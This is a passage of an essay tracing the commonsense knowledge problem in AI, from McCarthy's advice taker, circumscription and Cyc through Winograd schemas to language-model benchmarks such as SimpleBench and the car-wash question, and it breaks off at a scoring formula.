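# The commonsense knowledge problem in AI, from McCarthy and Cyc to large language models

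## McCarthy's advice taker and the problem it posed

The commonsense knowledge problem, one of the oldest in artificial intelligence, is how to give a machine the everyday knowledge that people rely on and almost never state, along with the ability to use it. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, told a story about an order for a bird cage in *Common Sense Reasoning*, part of a 1984 lecture. A builder delivers the cage without a top, and the customer refuses to pay because the bird might fly away. A judge would side with the customer, although nobody had mentioned a top. If the builder does put a top on and the customer wants a discount because the bird is a penguin, the builder wins, unless the customer had mentioned that beforehand. McCarthy took the story to show that, by convention, people don't bother to mention that a bird can fly, but they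 do mention that it can't, if that matters. The order also depends on knowing that a cage is meant to keep a bird in, that a large enough gap lets the bird out, and that a bird that has left by the window seldom comes back.

Commonsense knowledge is what nearly every adult knows about objects, people, time and actions but seldom says, such as that a car must be at the car wash to be washed. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, another part of the 1984 lecture, McCarthy pointed to the glass of water on his podium. Everyone in the room knew, without using the equations of fluid flow, that if he spilled it the glass would break and the water would splash less than ten feet. Davis and Marcus (2015) asked whether one can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot or in the pin. These questions sound silly because the answers are too obvious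 to write down. This is a problem for programs that learn from text, which cannot count on finding such knowledge there, as *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) points out.

Commonsense reasoning is applying the relevant part of that knowledge to a new situation. A machine could have the knowledge and still be unable to do this. For example, a person who knows that two objects often make a noise when they collide can use that fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, to explain a noise, or to explain a silence (brakes squealed but no crash followed, so the cars probably missed each other). Storing the fact in a machine does not determine which of these uses a situation calls for. Brachman and Levesque (2021), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, illustrate the difference with a quiz question. Knowing whether a wheelbarrow outweighs a grizzly bear might win a trivia game, but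 someone who says "use a little common sense" wants a person to use background knowledge in deciding what to do next.

### The advice taker

McCarthy presented *Programs with Common Sense* in November 1958 at a symposium in Teddington, England, and the proceedings appeared in 1959. The paper describes the advice taker, a program that did not yet exist. Programmers of the time improved a program by rewriting parts of it, but McCarthy wanted one that people could improve by making statements to it, even if they knew little or nothing about how it worked internally.

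McCarthy's reasons had to do with learning. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but McCarthy saw no way for it to discover an abstract principle of play. He thought that before a program could learn something, people had to be able to tell it that thing. They would do so in declarative sentences, written in a formal language. The order of such sentences matters less than the order of commands, and further sentences follow from them. He therefore defined a program as having common sense if it deduces for itself "a sufficiently wide class of immediate consequences" of what people tell it and what it already knows.

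The worked example is a trip to the airport. McCarthy is at his desk at home, his car is at home too, and he wants to be at the airport. He wrote the problem down as 16 premises, among them these:

| Premise | Plain reading |
|---|---|
| `at(I, desk)` | I am at my desk. |
| `at(car, home)` | The car is at home. |
| `at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)` | If x is in y and y is in z, then x is in z. |
| `at(I, y), at(y, x), at(z, x), walkable(x) → can(go(y, z, walking))` | If I am at y, and y and z both lie in a walkable place x, I can walk from y to z. |
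| `did(go(x, y, z)) → at(I, y)` | Once I have gone from x to y by means z, I am at y. |
| `want(at(I, airport))` | I want to be at the airport. |
| `x, canachult(x, prog(y, z), w), want(w) → do(y)` | If x holds, and from x doing y and then z ultimately brings about w, and I want w, then do y. |

A driving rule matches the walking rule, and two more facts make the home walkable and the county drivable. The odd word `canachult` apparently compresses "can achieve ultimately." McCarthy's derivation runs to eight lines, which come down to five moves:

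1. The desk and the car are both at home, and home is walkable, so `at(I, desk) → can(go(desk, car, walking))`.
2. Home and the airport are both in the county, and the county is drivable, so `at(I, car) → can(go(home, airport, driving))`.
3. By the rule about going, the walk puts me at the car and the drive puts me at the airport.
4. A general premise joins each action to its result, and another chains the two together: from `at(I, desk)`, walking and then driving ultimately achieves `at(I, airport)`.
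5. Since `want(at(I, airport))` is among the premises, the last rule in the table yields `do(go(desk, car, walking))`.

The last line is a command, and deducing it sets the program in motion.

All this assumes that the 16 premises have already been selected. McCarthy insisted that nearly all of them should be in the memory of any machine that finds its way around as well as a person does, rather than added for this particular trip. But the machine would also hold many other sentences, and running the deduction routine on all of them at once would take too long. Any intelligence the advice taker had would therefore lie in its procedures for choosing premises. McCarthy sketched one in which the program first looks for anything filed under `want(at(I, airport))`. Finding nothing, it tries the more general `want(at(I, x))`, where it finds the rules about walking and driving, and then `want(x)`,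 where it finds the premises about achieving goals. He admitted that this was not a complete answer.

### Bar-Hillel's objections

The printed discussion opens with the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who said the paper belonged in a proposed Journal of Half-Baked Ideas. His main objection concerned the choice of premises. Even if a machine somehow had "countless millions of facts" in memory, it would still have to find the few it needed for the problem at hand. This is the relevance problem. Bar-Hillel did not believe there could be a program that, given any problem, would divide all the facts in the universe into the relevant and the irrelevant. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later made the relevance problem a centerpiece of his case against AI.

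Bar-Hillel also denied that walking to the car followed from the premises in any serious sense. He objected that a taxi might be cheaper, or that one could cancel the flight. The premises did not mention the time of departure, the distance or the speed of the car, and he expected a sound argument to be many orders of magnitude more complex.

McCarthy replied that he had meant the example as an aid to thinking about kinds of reasoning, not as a practical problem for the program. He had left out sentences such as "it is possible to drive from my home to the airport" because n known places in the county would require n(n − 1)/2 of them, one for each pair. That is 190 sentences for twenty places and 499,500 for a thousand. People plainly don't carry such a list in their heads, so he thought it would be cheating to give one to the machine. He agreed that practical problems would need a more complex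 model, but thought that the small one already contained all the conceptual difficulties, and that solving them there would make it easy to add complexity.

McCarthy was right about the routes, since a few general rules can replace a table that grows with the square of the number of places. But this doesn't address Bar-Hillel's main worry, because a program must still select and apply those rules, and McCarthy's reply adds nothing to the paper's sketch of how it would do so. Three decades later, in *Artificial Intelligence, Logic and Formalizing Common Sense*, McCarthy (1990) described the typical commonsense situation as one in which the reasoner doesn't know which facts are relevant, and judged the advice taker "still far from being immediately realizable."

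The taxi objection is more serious than it looks, because the last premise in the table commands the first step of any plan that works, without comparing it with other plans. If the program also had rules about taxis, it would deduce a command to call one as well as a command to walk to the car. Telling it that the car has a dead battery wouldn't remove the command to walk to the car, because in ordinary logic a new fact never cancels an old conclusion.

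The proposal led directly to little programming. *Recursive Functions of Symbolic Expressions and Their Computation by Machine* explains that McCarthy's group designed the programming language LISP to make experiments with the advice taker easier. *Artificial Intelligence*, an MIT progress report by McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, mentions that Minsky and a colleague had begun to program a version. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy (1986) could name only one main attempt from the years that followed, a 1964 Harvard dissertation. He had held off because he first wanted to learn how to express commonsense knowledge in logic. That turned out to be hard in two ways that were not apparent in the airport example.

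### What stays the same, and what must be taken back

The 1958 premises do not represent time. Once McCarthy has walked to the car, `at(I, desk)` is false, but nothing in the formalism removes it. A later version of the formalism attaches every fact to a situation, a state of the world at a moment, and writes `result(e, s)` for the situation that follows when event e happens in situation s. But then we can no longer infer that the car is at home after the walk from the fact that it was at home before. Someone has to state explicitly that walking moves neither the car nor the airport.

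In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes gave the name "frame problem" to the problem of representing what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. McCarthy (1987), in *The Frame Problem Today*, illustrates it with blocks that a robot can move and paint. Moving a block changes its place, and painting it changes its color. The program also needs sentences such as `color(y, result(move(x, l), s)) = color(y, s)`, which means that moving block x to place l doesn't change the color of block y. With m kinds of action and n properties, there are mn of these "frame axioms." A hundred actions and two hundred properties would need 20,000, nearly all of them stating that an action doesn't change a property. People aren't aware of holding such a list, and they don't recite one when they describe an action.

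The dead battery exposed the second difficulty. Logicians call ordinary deduction monotonic because adding premises can add conclusions but never remove any. In everyday reasoning, new information can overturn a conclusion without contradicting the earlier facts. For example, someone who learns that a friend has a car may decide to ask for a ride, drop the idea on hearing that the car is being fixed, and take it up again on hearing that it will be ready in half an hour.

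A programmer also cannot solve the problem by writing every exception into the rule. A rowboat will get you across a river if it has oars, the oars are unbroken, and they fit the rowlocks, but someone can always think of another condition. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy imagines giving someone the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The solver suggests walking upstream to a bridge. When McCarthy objects that the puzzle mentions no bridge, the solver replies that it doesn't rule one out either, and when McCarthy excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter.

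McCarthy's remedy, circumscription, is a formal rule for jumping to the conclusion that the things the facts require to have some property are the only things that have it. Suppose the facts are that A is a block, B is a block and C is a block. Deduction cannot show that there are no others. Circumscription adds a general sentence, in which F(Φ) stands for the facts with the description Φ put in place of "is a block":

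`F(Φ) ∧ ∀x(Φ(x) → isblock(x)) → ∀x(isblock(x) → Φ(x))`

Under circumscription, if a description meets every requirement the facts place on blocks, and applies only to blocks, then it applies to every block. If the facts are that A, B and C are blocks, the description "is A, B or C" meets both conditions, so A, B and C are the only blocks. Adding the fact that D is a block makes the description fail the first condition, so the conclusion no longer follows, and no one has to delete it. Similarly, a boat will cross a river unless something prevents it, and circumscription lets the program conjecture that the only things preventing it are those that follow from the facts at hand. If no leak follows from them, the program plans to row.

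The same device can express the default that properties persist unless an action disturbs them, which would remove the need for most frame axioms, but it did not work smoothly at first. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, complained that researchers had mostly not tested whether such logics gave the expected results on practical problems. In their own test, the Yale shooting problem, someone loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man. The obvious formalization allows the man to die, but it equally allows the gun to become unloaded during the wait. Lifschitz, in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, recounts how a solution that Raymond Reiter had proposed in 1980 was distrusted for years, until work on logic programming and satisfiability solvers vindicated it and made it a basis for applications.

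So the frame problem has largely been solved as a problem of notation, but the relevance problem remains. McCarthy noted that a conclusion reached by circumscription is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account, which Bar-Hillel doubted a machine could do. Writing the facts down was no easier. In 1986 McCarthy still found a general commonsense database "elusive" because each time he settled on some axioms, he could think of a case they didn't fit. The rule that birds fly, for example, doesn't hold for penguins, dead birds, or birds with their feet encased in concrete.

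### MYCIN and the cholera patient

By then AI had practical successes that used no common sense. These were expert systems, programs that hold a specialist's knowledge of one narrow field as rules. MYCIN, among the best known, advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It asked about symptoms and laboratory results and recommended antibiotics. According to McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, when used as intended it scored better than practicing physicians and about as well as experts in bacterial diseases.

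McCarthy then considered a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of fluid loss long before then. MYCIN's rules cover bacteria, symptoms, tests and treatments, but not illness or death, and the program does not predict what a treatment will do to the patient.

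McCarthy called such programs brittle because they were hard to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually could not recognize their own limits. Brittle programs tend to fail badly just outside the situations their builders foresaw. A rule about replacing fluids would have fixed MYCIN's advice on cholera, but someone would have had to foresee the case, whereas a person who knows that the point of treatment is to keep the patient alive has a reason to ask what else the disease is doing. McCarthy did not think the omission made MYCIN useless, since the physician would presumably know that the diarrhea needed treatment too and would look elsewhere for how to treat it.

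## Dreyfus's objection and Cyc, the attempt to write common sense down

MYCIN gave bad advice on cholera because the program didn't contain the fact that a dead patient is not cured. One remedy is to add that fact, along with everything else that people know but seldom say. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to do this. Hubert Dreyfus, who had been arguing against AI since he taught philosophy at MIT in the mid-1960s, thought that no number of facts would be enough.

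### Know-how and the endless list

Dreyfus gave a compact version of his argument in a 1988 essay with his brother Stuart, a professor of industrial engineering. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* begins by tracing, from Plato to the AI laboratories, the assumption that understanding a domain means having a theory of it, made up of elements that mean the same thing in every context and rules that relate them. This approach works in physics, and AI researchers took it for granted that it would also work for everyday settings such as living rooms and birthday parties.

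The Dreyfuses' first premise against this view is that everyday understanding is largely a skill. A child who plays with liquids and solids every day for several years learns to recognize typical cases and respond to them in typical ways. She gains know-how, which the Dreyfuses define as knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. Someone using a hammer also exercises a skill, and does so in a setting of tools, purposes and social roles that she need not have represented to herself as facts.

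Their second premise is that no one can apply stated facts and rules without further background. People who try to spell out commonsense physics, they say, either need more common sense to understand what they have written, or produce formulas too complex to be in a child's mind. McCarthy's rowboat shows the difficulty. The boat will cross the river unless something prevents it, and a leak prevents it, but a slow leak on a narrow river doesn't. A rule about slow leaks would have to specify how slow the leak and how narrow the river must be.

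If both premises hold, the list of facts never ends. The Dreyfuses' example is the philosopher Edmund Husserl, who spent 25 years trying to spell out the contents of a person's representation of everyday objects. He kept having to include more of the person's understanding of the everyday world, and in old age he called the work an "infinite task." They saw Marvin Minsky starting on the same task in 1973, when he proposed "frames," data structures for stereotyped situations such as a child's birthday party, with slots that hold default values until better information arrives. Minsky had hoped that a few hundred thousand facts would be enough, but by 1982 he told a reporter that AI was one of the hardest problems science had ever taken on.

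McCarthy (1986) had already answered an earlier version of the argument, which contained nearly the same passage on commonsense physics. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, he agreed that the commonsense knowledge problem was unsolved, but wrote that "you need more than that fact to prove it unsolvable." People had formulated the problem in the 1950s, and formal logics that can withdraw a conclusion had arrived only in the late 1970s. He also doubted that a stock of typical cases was a real alternative to a theory, since it wasn't clear how "typical" differed from the generality that a theory needs. And the Dreyfuses had not described the ability to recognize that a new case resembles an old one. People don't notice any steps when they do this, but they notice very little of what their brains do.

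I think these replies succeed against the claim that common sense has no theory, which the Dreyfuses suggested only as a possibility. The replies don't address the second premise.

A partial answer to this objection is that a computer can apply a rule without understanding it. The computer only matches symbols, so it needs no further background knowledge to apply the rule. But MYCIN applied its rules this way when it prescribed tetracycline to a dying patient. The objection still leaves the practical question of whether people can write enough rules that applying them blindly seldom goes wrong.

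The Dreyfuses had a higher opinion of neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections among many simple units, because a network needs no theory of its subject. But they suspected that the commonsense knowledge problem would return when a network had to generalize. A trained network should treat a new input like earlier inputs of the same type, and it is unclear what counts as the same type. Similarly, when an intelligence test asks people to continue a sequence, there is always more than one possible answer, and most people agree only because they share a sense of what is simple and reasonable. A designer can build a network that never makes unwanted generalizations, but then it has the designer's common sense for only one context.

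The Dreyfuses concluded that to generalize as people do, a network must share people's sense of which outputs are appropriate. They inferred that it must also share people's needs, desires and emotions, and have a humanlike body that can move and be injured. This last step is the weakest, because even if people's needs and bodies explain why they sort things as they do, a network might learn to sort things the same way from a large enough record of what people say and do, without having the needs itself.

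### Why Lenat wanted to enter it by hand

Before Cyc, Lenat had written programs that made discoveries for a while and then stopped. His Automated Mathematician of 1976 started with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 rules of thumb. It arrived at the prime numbers, then drifted into trivial arithmetic. A successor that could invent its own rules of thumb also stopped making discoveries. Lenat concluded that people keep having ideas because they can draw on vast knowledge of other things.

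Expert systems lacked common sense too. Lenat often told of one that diagnosed his rusty car with measles because it had reddish spots. Expert systems were also laborious to build, because each team started from scratch with its own vocabulary, and one system could not use another's rules. A shared store of common sense would give all of them knowledge to use when their own rules did not cover a case.

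No one could copy that store of common sense out of books, because even children's encyclopedias leave it out, and saying it aloud would confuse or insult the listener. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of what it would contain: people eat only when awake, nobody remembers the future, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Cyc's first plan, in 1985, was to encode 400 sample encyclopedia articles along with the background a reader needs. The team soon decided that encoding the background was the main task. One early test passage reported that Napoleon died in 1821 and that Wellington was greatly saddened. To understand it, a reader has to know about death and war, and that a man may mourn his enemy.

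Lenat also argued that a program could not pick up this knowledge by reading, because reading depends on it. For example, a story might say that Mary pours water into a teakettle and, when it whistles, pours the water into her cup. Japanese has different words for cold and hot water, so a translator must know that the kettle heats the water. He thought machine learning had the same circularity, since one learns at the fringe of what one already knows. He saw no way out except what he called priming the pump, in which people would enter about a million axioms by hand, after which the program could begin to read and learn for itself.

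### How Cyc draws a conclusion

Cyc's knowledge base consists of concepts and assertions about them in CycL, a formal language built on predicate logic. General assertions greatly reduce the number of statements people have to enter, as they did with McCarthy's routes. In 1995, for example, Cyc had about a thousand occupations. Its builders entered one assertion, that two professions are likely to be independent unless one is a specialization of the other, instead of a million statements such as "surgeons are rarely masons."

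Most assertions are true only by default. Lenat's team at first gave each one a numerical degree of certainty, but this became unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc now compares the arguments for and against a conclusion. Each assertion also belongs to a context, called a microtheory, whose assertions all rest on the same assumptions. The same knowledge base can therefore contain a microtheory about vampires and one about office work.

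One of Lenat's examples is that you can usually see people's noses. Here is a small version of it in simplified CycL, for a well-lit office:

```
(isa Ann Surgeon)
(isa Bob Mason)
(genls Surgeon Person)
(genls Mason Person)
(facing Ann Bob)
(implies (and (isa ?X Person) (isa ?Y Person) (facing ?X ?Y))
         (canSee ?X (NoseOf ?Y)))
```

The first line means that Ann is a surgeon, and the third means that every surgeon is a person. Names with question marks are variables. Suppose someone asks whether Ann can see Bob's nose, which is written `(canSee Ann (NoseOf Bob))`.

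1. The inference engine, the part of Cyc that draws conclusions, finds no assertion that answers the question directly. It looks for a rule whose conclusion has the right form and finds the last entry, with Ann for `?X` and Bob for `?Y`.
2. To use the rule, it must establish that Ann is a person, that Bob is a person, and that Ann is facing Bob.
3. Ann is a surgeon and every surgeon is a person, so Ann is a person. Bob is a person because he is a mason. The fifth line supplies the rest.
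4. The engine finds no argument on the other side, so it answers yes, and it can list the assertions it used.

If the lights fail, Cyc uses the microtheory for total darkness, which asserts that nobody can see anything. The office rule assumes adequate light, and when Cyc imports a rule into another context, it must add as a condition any assumption that the two contexts don't share. In the dark that condition fails, so the rule doesn't apply and Cyc answers no. The knowledge base can therefore hold both assertions without contradiction. But if the lights are on and Bob has wrapped a scarf around his face, Cyc will still answer yes unless someone has entered something about scarves.

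Finding the right rule is easy among six entries, but among millions it becomes the relevance problem. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, thought that Lenat had at first seen the search for correct inferences as the main difficulty. Cyc's builders gave up any guarantee that the engine would find every conclusion that follows, in return for speed and a richer language. Much of their answer to the relevance problem was to keep adding specialized reasoners by hand, each fast on one kind of question. There were two in 1986, 20 by 1990 and more than 1,100 by 2022. The most general reasoner was so slow that the team switched it off in 2010.

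### Predictions and results

By 1995, according to Lenat, the project had taken a person-century of effort and contained about 100,000 concepts and a million hand-entered axioms. Liu's *Cyc*, a long and hostile history of the project, puts the later totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million. Lenat was often optimistic about what would follow, but in 1990 he and his colleague R. V. Guha gave the project no better than a 50 to 60 percent chance of success, as Copeland notes in *CYC*, a philosopher's critique from 1997.

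| Year | What Lenat expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 30,000 encyclopedia articles in Cyc by 1993 | The team turned to the background that articles leave out |
| 1990 | Human-level breadth and depth of knowledge early in the next century | Cyc had about 1.5 million assertions in 2001 |
| 1995 | Great progress within ten years in reading and learning | In 2023 people still checked each new axiom by hand |
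| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007, with the public's help | Cyc had about 30 million some 15 years after that date |

The totals suggest that Cyc never began to learn for itself. A million axioms in 100 person-years is 10,000 per person-year, and 30 million in 2,000 person-years is 15,000. Learning for itself should have raised the rate many times over. Liu does find that entering axioms became about seven times cheaper after 2015, but this may only be because much of the new material consisted of business rules that clients had already written down.

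The missing step was getting Cyc to read. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in 1995, published very few examples of Cyc translating English into CycL, all of them simple. One, which the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt recorded in 1994, was "A girl is on a white lounge chair." In 2006 Cycorp described a system that gathered facts from text and had Cyc check them. Human reviewers judged about half of the resulting sentences correct.

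Cyc did find paying customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes work with the Cleveland Clinic, where doctors could type requests such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" and see the chain of reasoning behind each match. Other clients wanted a database on terrorists or a way to detect insider trading. Lenat said in 2019 that the clinic's system had needed 120,000 new assertions, but that 95 percent of the assertions it used to answer queries were already in Cyc. If so, Cyc delivered some of the reuse he had promised. It is harder to tell how much of that reused knowledge was common sense. Former employees whom Liu quotes thought that the systems relied heavily on solutions hand-built for each client.

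Davis and Marcus complained in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do, and that they could not tell how much of it dealt with commonsense inference. In *Evaluating CYC*, Davis (2016) reported that AI researchers on the whole, including many who worked on representing knowledge, regarded it as "a very elaborate failure" and used almost any other source of everyday facts instead. Most of the published inferences only combined categories with simple restrictions on what can go with what. Davis did not doubt that nearly all of Cyc's assertions were true, since people had written them, but it was hard to measure how much was missing. He also pointed out that customers had been paying for 30 years and must have been reasonably satisfied, though he could not say what that meant without knowing how they used Cyc.

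Copeland found a problem in Cyc's foundations. Guha had proposed a way for Cyc to solve the Yale shooting problem without concluding that the gun had unloaded itself. Cyc would select the sequence of events in which the changes had known causes. Its knowledge base includes the fact that shooting people kills them, so it can explain the death but not the unloading. But Copeland argued that this works only as long as the knowledge base omits the fact that taking the bullets out of a gun unloads it. Once that fact is added, Cyc can explain both sequences. This is a damaging example for a project whose method was to keep adding true facts.

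### Lenat's defense and Dreyfus's stronger claim

Lenat's last paper, *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, written with Gary Marcus in 2023, defends Cyc on the grounds that a person can inspect its explicit reasoning step by step, which the language models of the time didn't allow. Lenat and Marcus proposed combining the two, so that a system like Cyc could check a language model's output. If Cyc wrongly infers that Ann can see Bob's nose, someone can find the rule responsible and add scarves to it. A doctor choosing patients for a study has good reason to want to be able to trace errors this way. But the steps show only that a conclusion follows from Cyc's assertions, as the wrong one about Bob's nose did. They don't show whether Cyc had the other facts that mattered.

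The same paper undermines Lenat's original case for entering common sense by hand. In 1995 he had argued that programs could not learn to read until people had given them about a million axioms. He and Marcus now judged that ChatGPT and Google's Bard were often better than Cyc at understanding language, and they hoped that such models could translate English into CycL. Language models had learned to read without the axioms, and hand entry had failed to get Cyc to the point where it could learn for itself.

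Cyc's history fits Dreyfus's stronger claim, that no list of facts and rules could capture everyday understanding, but doesn't prove it. Lenat gave up looking for a single general account of time, space or causality and accepted many microtheories that together cover the common cases. This is closer to the vast number of special cases the Dreyfuses described than to a theory. But Copeland warned that the project might fail because the task was too difficult, leaving open whether its assumptions were true. Cyc could have fallen short because the list is endless, or because it is very long and a hundred or so people were too few to write it. One way to tell would have been to test Cyc on new everyday questions every few years and see whether its mistakes became rarer as the knowledge base grew, but Cycorp never published such a record.

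## Testing common sense, from Winograd schemas to today's language models

In 2010, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, an outside test of common sense that Cycorp could have used for Cyc. It is based on a kind of sentence from Terry Winograd's 1972 thesis. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in a word or two, in which the same pronoun refers to different things. In the best-known example, "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," readers take "it" to be the trophy. When "small" replaces "large," they take "it" to be the suitcase, usually without noticing that the pronoun was ambiguous.

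The pairing defeats simple shortcuts. A program that always picks the noun nearest to the pronoun answers "the suitcase" both times, so it gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The same is true of any rule that ignores the word that changes, because the two sentences are otherwise identical. The examiners pick one sentence from each pair at random, so such a rule has a 50 percent chance of getting each question right. Shortcuts based on the changed word could still work, so Levesque ruled out pairs in which that word plainly fits only one of the nouns. For example, if some women stop taking their pills because "they" are pregnant, the pronoun can't refer to the pills. He also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by counting how often words such as "racecar" and "fast" appear together. People get about 95 percent of the questions right.

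*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) covers the challenge's only contest, held in 2016, and the progress that followed. Six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems from published writing, and the best scored 58 percent. Most contestants had given their programs only the facts needed for the published examples, and those programs did no better than chance on new problems. In May 2019 Kocijan and his colleagues used a language model to reach 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 sentences, and by November another team had reached 90.1 percent, also with a language model.

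### What a network learns from predicting words

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. During training, the network takes in the beginning of a passage and gives each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then adjusts the network's connections slightly to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. It repeats this over many billions of words. The 2019 models filled in words missing from the middle of a passage, but the principle is the same.

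Nobody enters facts into a language model by hand. Lenat was right that writers leave common sense out, but they also rely on it when they choose what to write. Hardly anyone writes that large things don't fit into small ones, but people do write that they sent a sofa back because the doorway was too narrow, or that a child has outgrown her shoes. A network could memorize each of these sentences separately, but it will predict new ones better if its connections capture what they have in common. Once the network is trained, a researcher can pose the trophy question by replacing "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase," and checking which version the model gives the higher probability. Developers now usually train the models further to follow instructions, so anyone can ask the question directly.

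Language models acquired a great deal of everyday knowledge this way, without Lenat's million axioms or the human body that Dreyfus thought a network would need.

### Why the test's authors were not persuaded

Davis had written most of the schemas, but in 2022 he and his coauthors, including Marcus, concluded that solving them does not show common sense. Some of their reasons concern flaws in the test. Word association alone is enough to solve 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" is enough to pick out the roof, because people repair roofs far more often than trees. Other researchers found that the scoring was lax and that knowledge of the answers had leaked into the training data. When they corrected for such problems, the models' scores dropped significantly.

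The main reason the authors give is that they wrongly assumed a program must solve the sentences the way people do. A person who knows why the trophy doesn't fit can use the same knowledge to load a van, follow a story about packing, or judge whether a quart of milk will go into a bottle. A program that has learned to resolve pronouns might not be able to do any of this. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis about this in February 2011, predicting that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence without getting any closer to understanding language.

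In 2015 Davis and Marcus also objected more broadly to the idea that common sense will come from more data. They argued that a few everyday situations are very common but there are endlessly many rare ones, so a program can do well on the common ones while most of the problem remains unsolved. For example, a phrase like "gymnasts writing novels" is easy to understand but almost never occurs. Today's language models have no trouble with that phrase, but the argument is stronger for rare situations in which the usual answer is wrong, because a program that has learned what people usually say will give that answer.

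They also think that a program can give plausible answers without a model of the world. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) illustrates the difference with astronomy. Kepler's laws predicted where the planets would appear, but Newton's also applied to cannonballs and tides. A language model might likewise predict sentences about boxes and shelves very well but fail when someone arranges the boxes in an unusual way. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus and Davis write that their own proposal for reasoning about containers would require knowledge of objects, time, geometry and actions, along with a logic to combine them. Marcus was still arguing in December 2025, in Marketplace's *large language models versus world models*, that explicit world models are the key to human-level AI.

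According to *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026), Davis's survey of 139 commonsense benchmarks found mislabeled answers, narrow coverage, and confusion about what the tests were measuring. In HellaSwag, a popular benchmark, models must choose the most sensible ending to a passage. Some of the endings are ungrammatical, and models often pick the same ending even when researchers replace the passage with irrelevant text, so a model can score well without using the passage. Mislabeled answers can also lower the score of a model that reasons correctly.

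### The moving bar

Defenders of language models reply that critics demand a harder test whenever a model passes the current one. The complaint has some merit. The Winograd challenge's designers expected that a program able to pass it would have a reasonable amount of common sense. After programs passed, they suggested harder tasks, such as answering free-form questions about a long document or carrying out a new task from verbal instructions. Language models now do both routinely. Kocijan and colleagues admit that if they had required programs to explain their answers, they would probably have written about how hard the explanations were to grade.

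In *somewhat contra marcus on ai scaling*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that people don't have tidy world models either, only messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well. To compare people with models, he asked a five-year-old the questions that Marcus had put to a language model. If he is right, a silly mistake doesn't prove that a model lacks what people have.

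The complaint that critics keep raising the bar is less fair to Hofstadter, who gave his warning eight years before any program did well. A new test is legitimate if ordinary people pass it easily. The important question is whether such tests are getting harder to devise. SimpleBench gives some indication. It has 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks, each with six options, so guessing would score about 17 percent.

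| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | o1-preview | 41.7% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 76.4% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 81.9% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 86.5% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% |
| | Nine people | 83.7% |

The introduction on the SimpleBench site still describes people as ahead of every model, but it is older than the leaderboard. Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026) recorded the leaderboard's September scores. The models' lead over people is too small to mean much. The nine participants gave 225 answers, 25 each, so the margin of error is about five points either way even if we treat every answer as independent. The 45-point rise in model scores over about two years is far too large for that margin to explain.

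### The car-wash question

In February 2026 a question spread across social media: if someone wants to wash their car and the car wash is 50 meters away, should they walk or drive? All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking. In a follow-up test of 53 models, only five answered correctly every time. Davis and Marcus had worried about this kind of case, since walking is normally good advice for 50 meters, but here the car has to get there too.

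Researchers soon collected similar questions. The best of eight models got 80.3 percent on the hundred brainteasers in *BrainBench* (2026), which attributes the errors to rules of thumb that usually work rather than to missing knowledge. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct answer to such a question is hard to interpret. A model might say "drive" because the car has to be there, or because it favors driving whenever someone asks about a car wash. To tell which, we can ask about someone going to the car wash to buy a gift card. The first model would now say "walk," and the second would still say "drive."

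Li and colleagues first tested seven models with public weights, so they could read the exact probabilities of "walk" and "drive." They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a coffee shop, where distance should decide the answer. A model that fully applied the constraint would favor driving to the car wash just as strongly at every distance, but none of the seven did. In each, the preference for walking faded with distance along nearly the same curve for both destinations, and the need for the car only lowered the curve. Six of the models favored walking to a car wash 100 meters away and switched to driving between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, favored driving at every distance, but mainly because it had little preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 meters away.

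Their main experiment, CORE-100, is a paired test, which changes one fact in a question and checks whether the answer changes as it should. It has 100 everyday scenarios, each in two versions. An unstated constraint applies in one version, and a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes it in the other. Five people judged each version. Li and colleagues kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the better action in each version and two auditors agreed that nothing else had changed. They settled on the pairs before showing them to any model. Ten models then each chose between two actions, seven times per version.

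The score is called selectivity:

`S = p_A − p_R`

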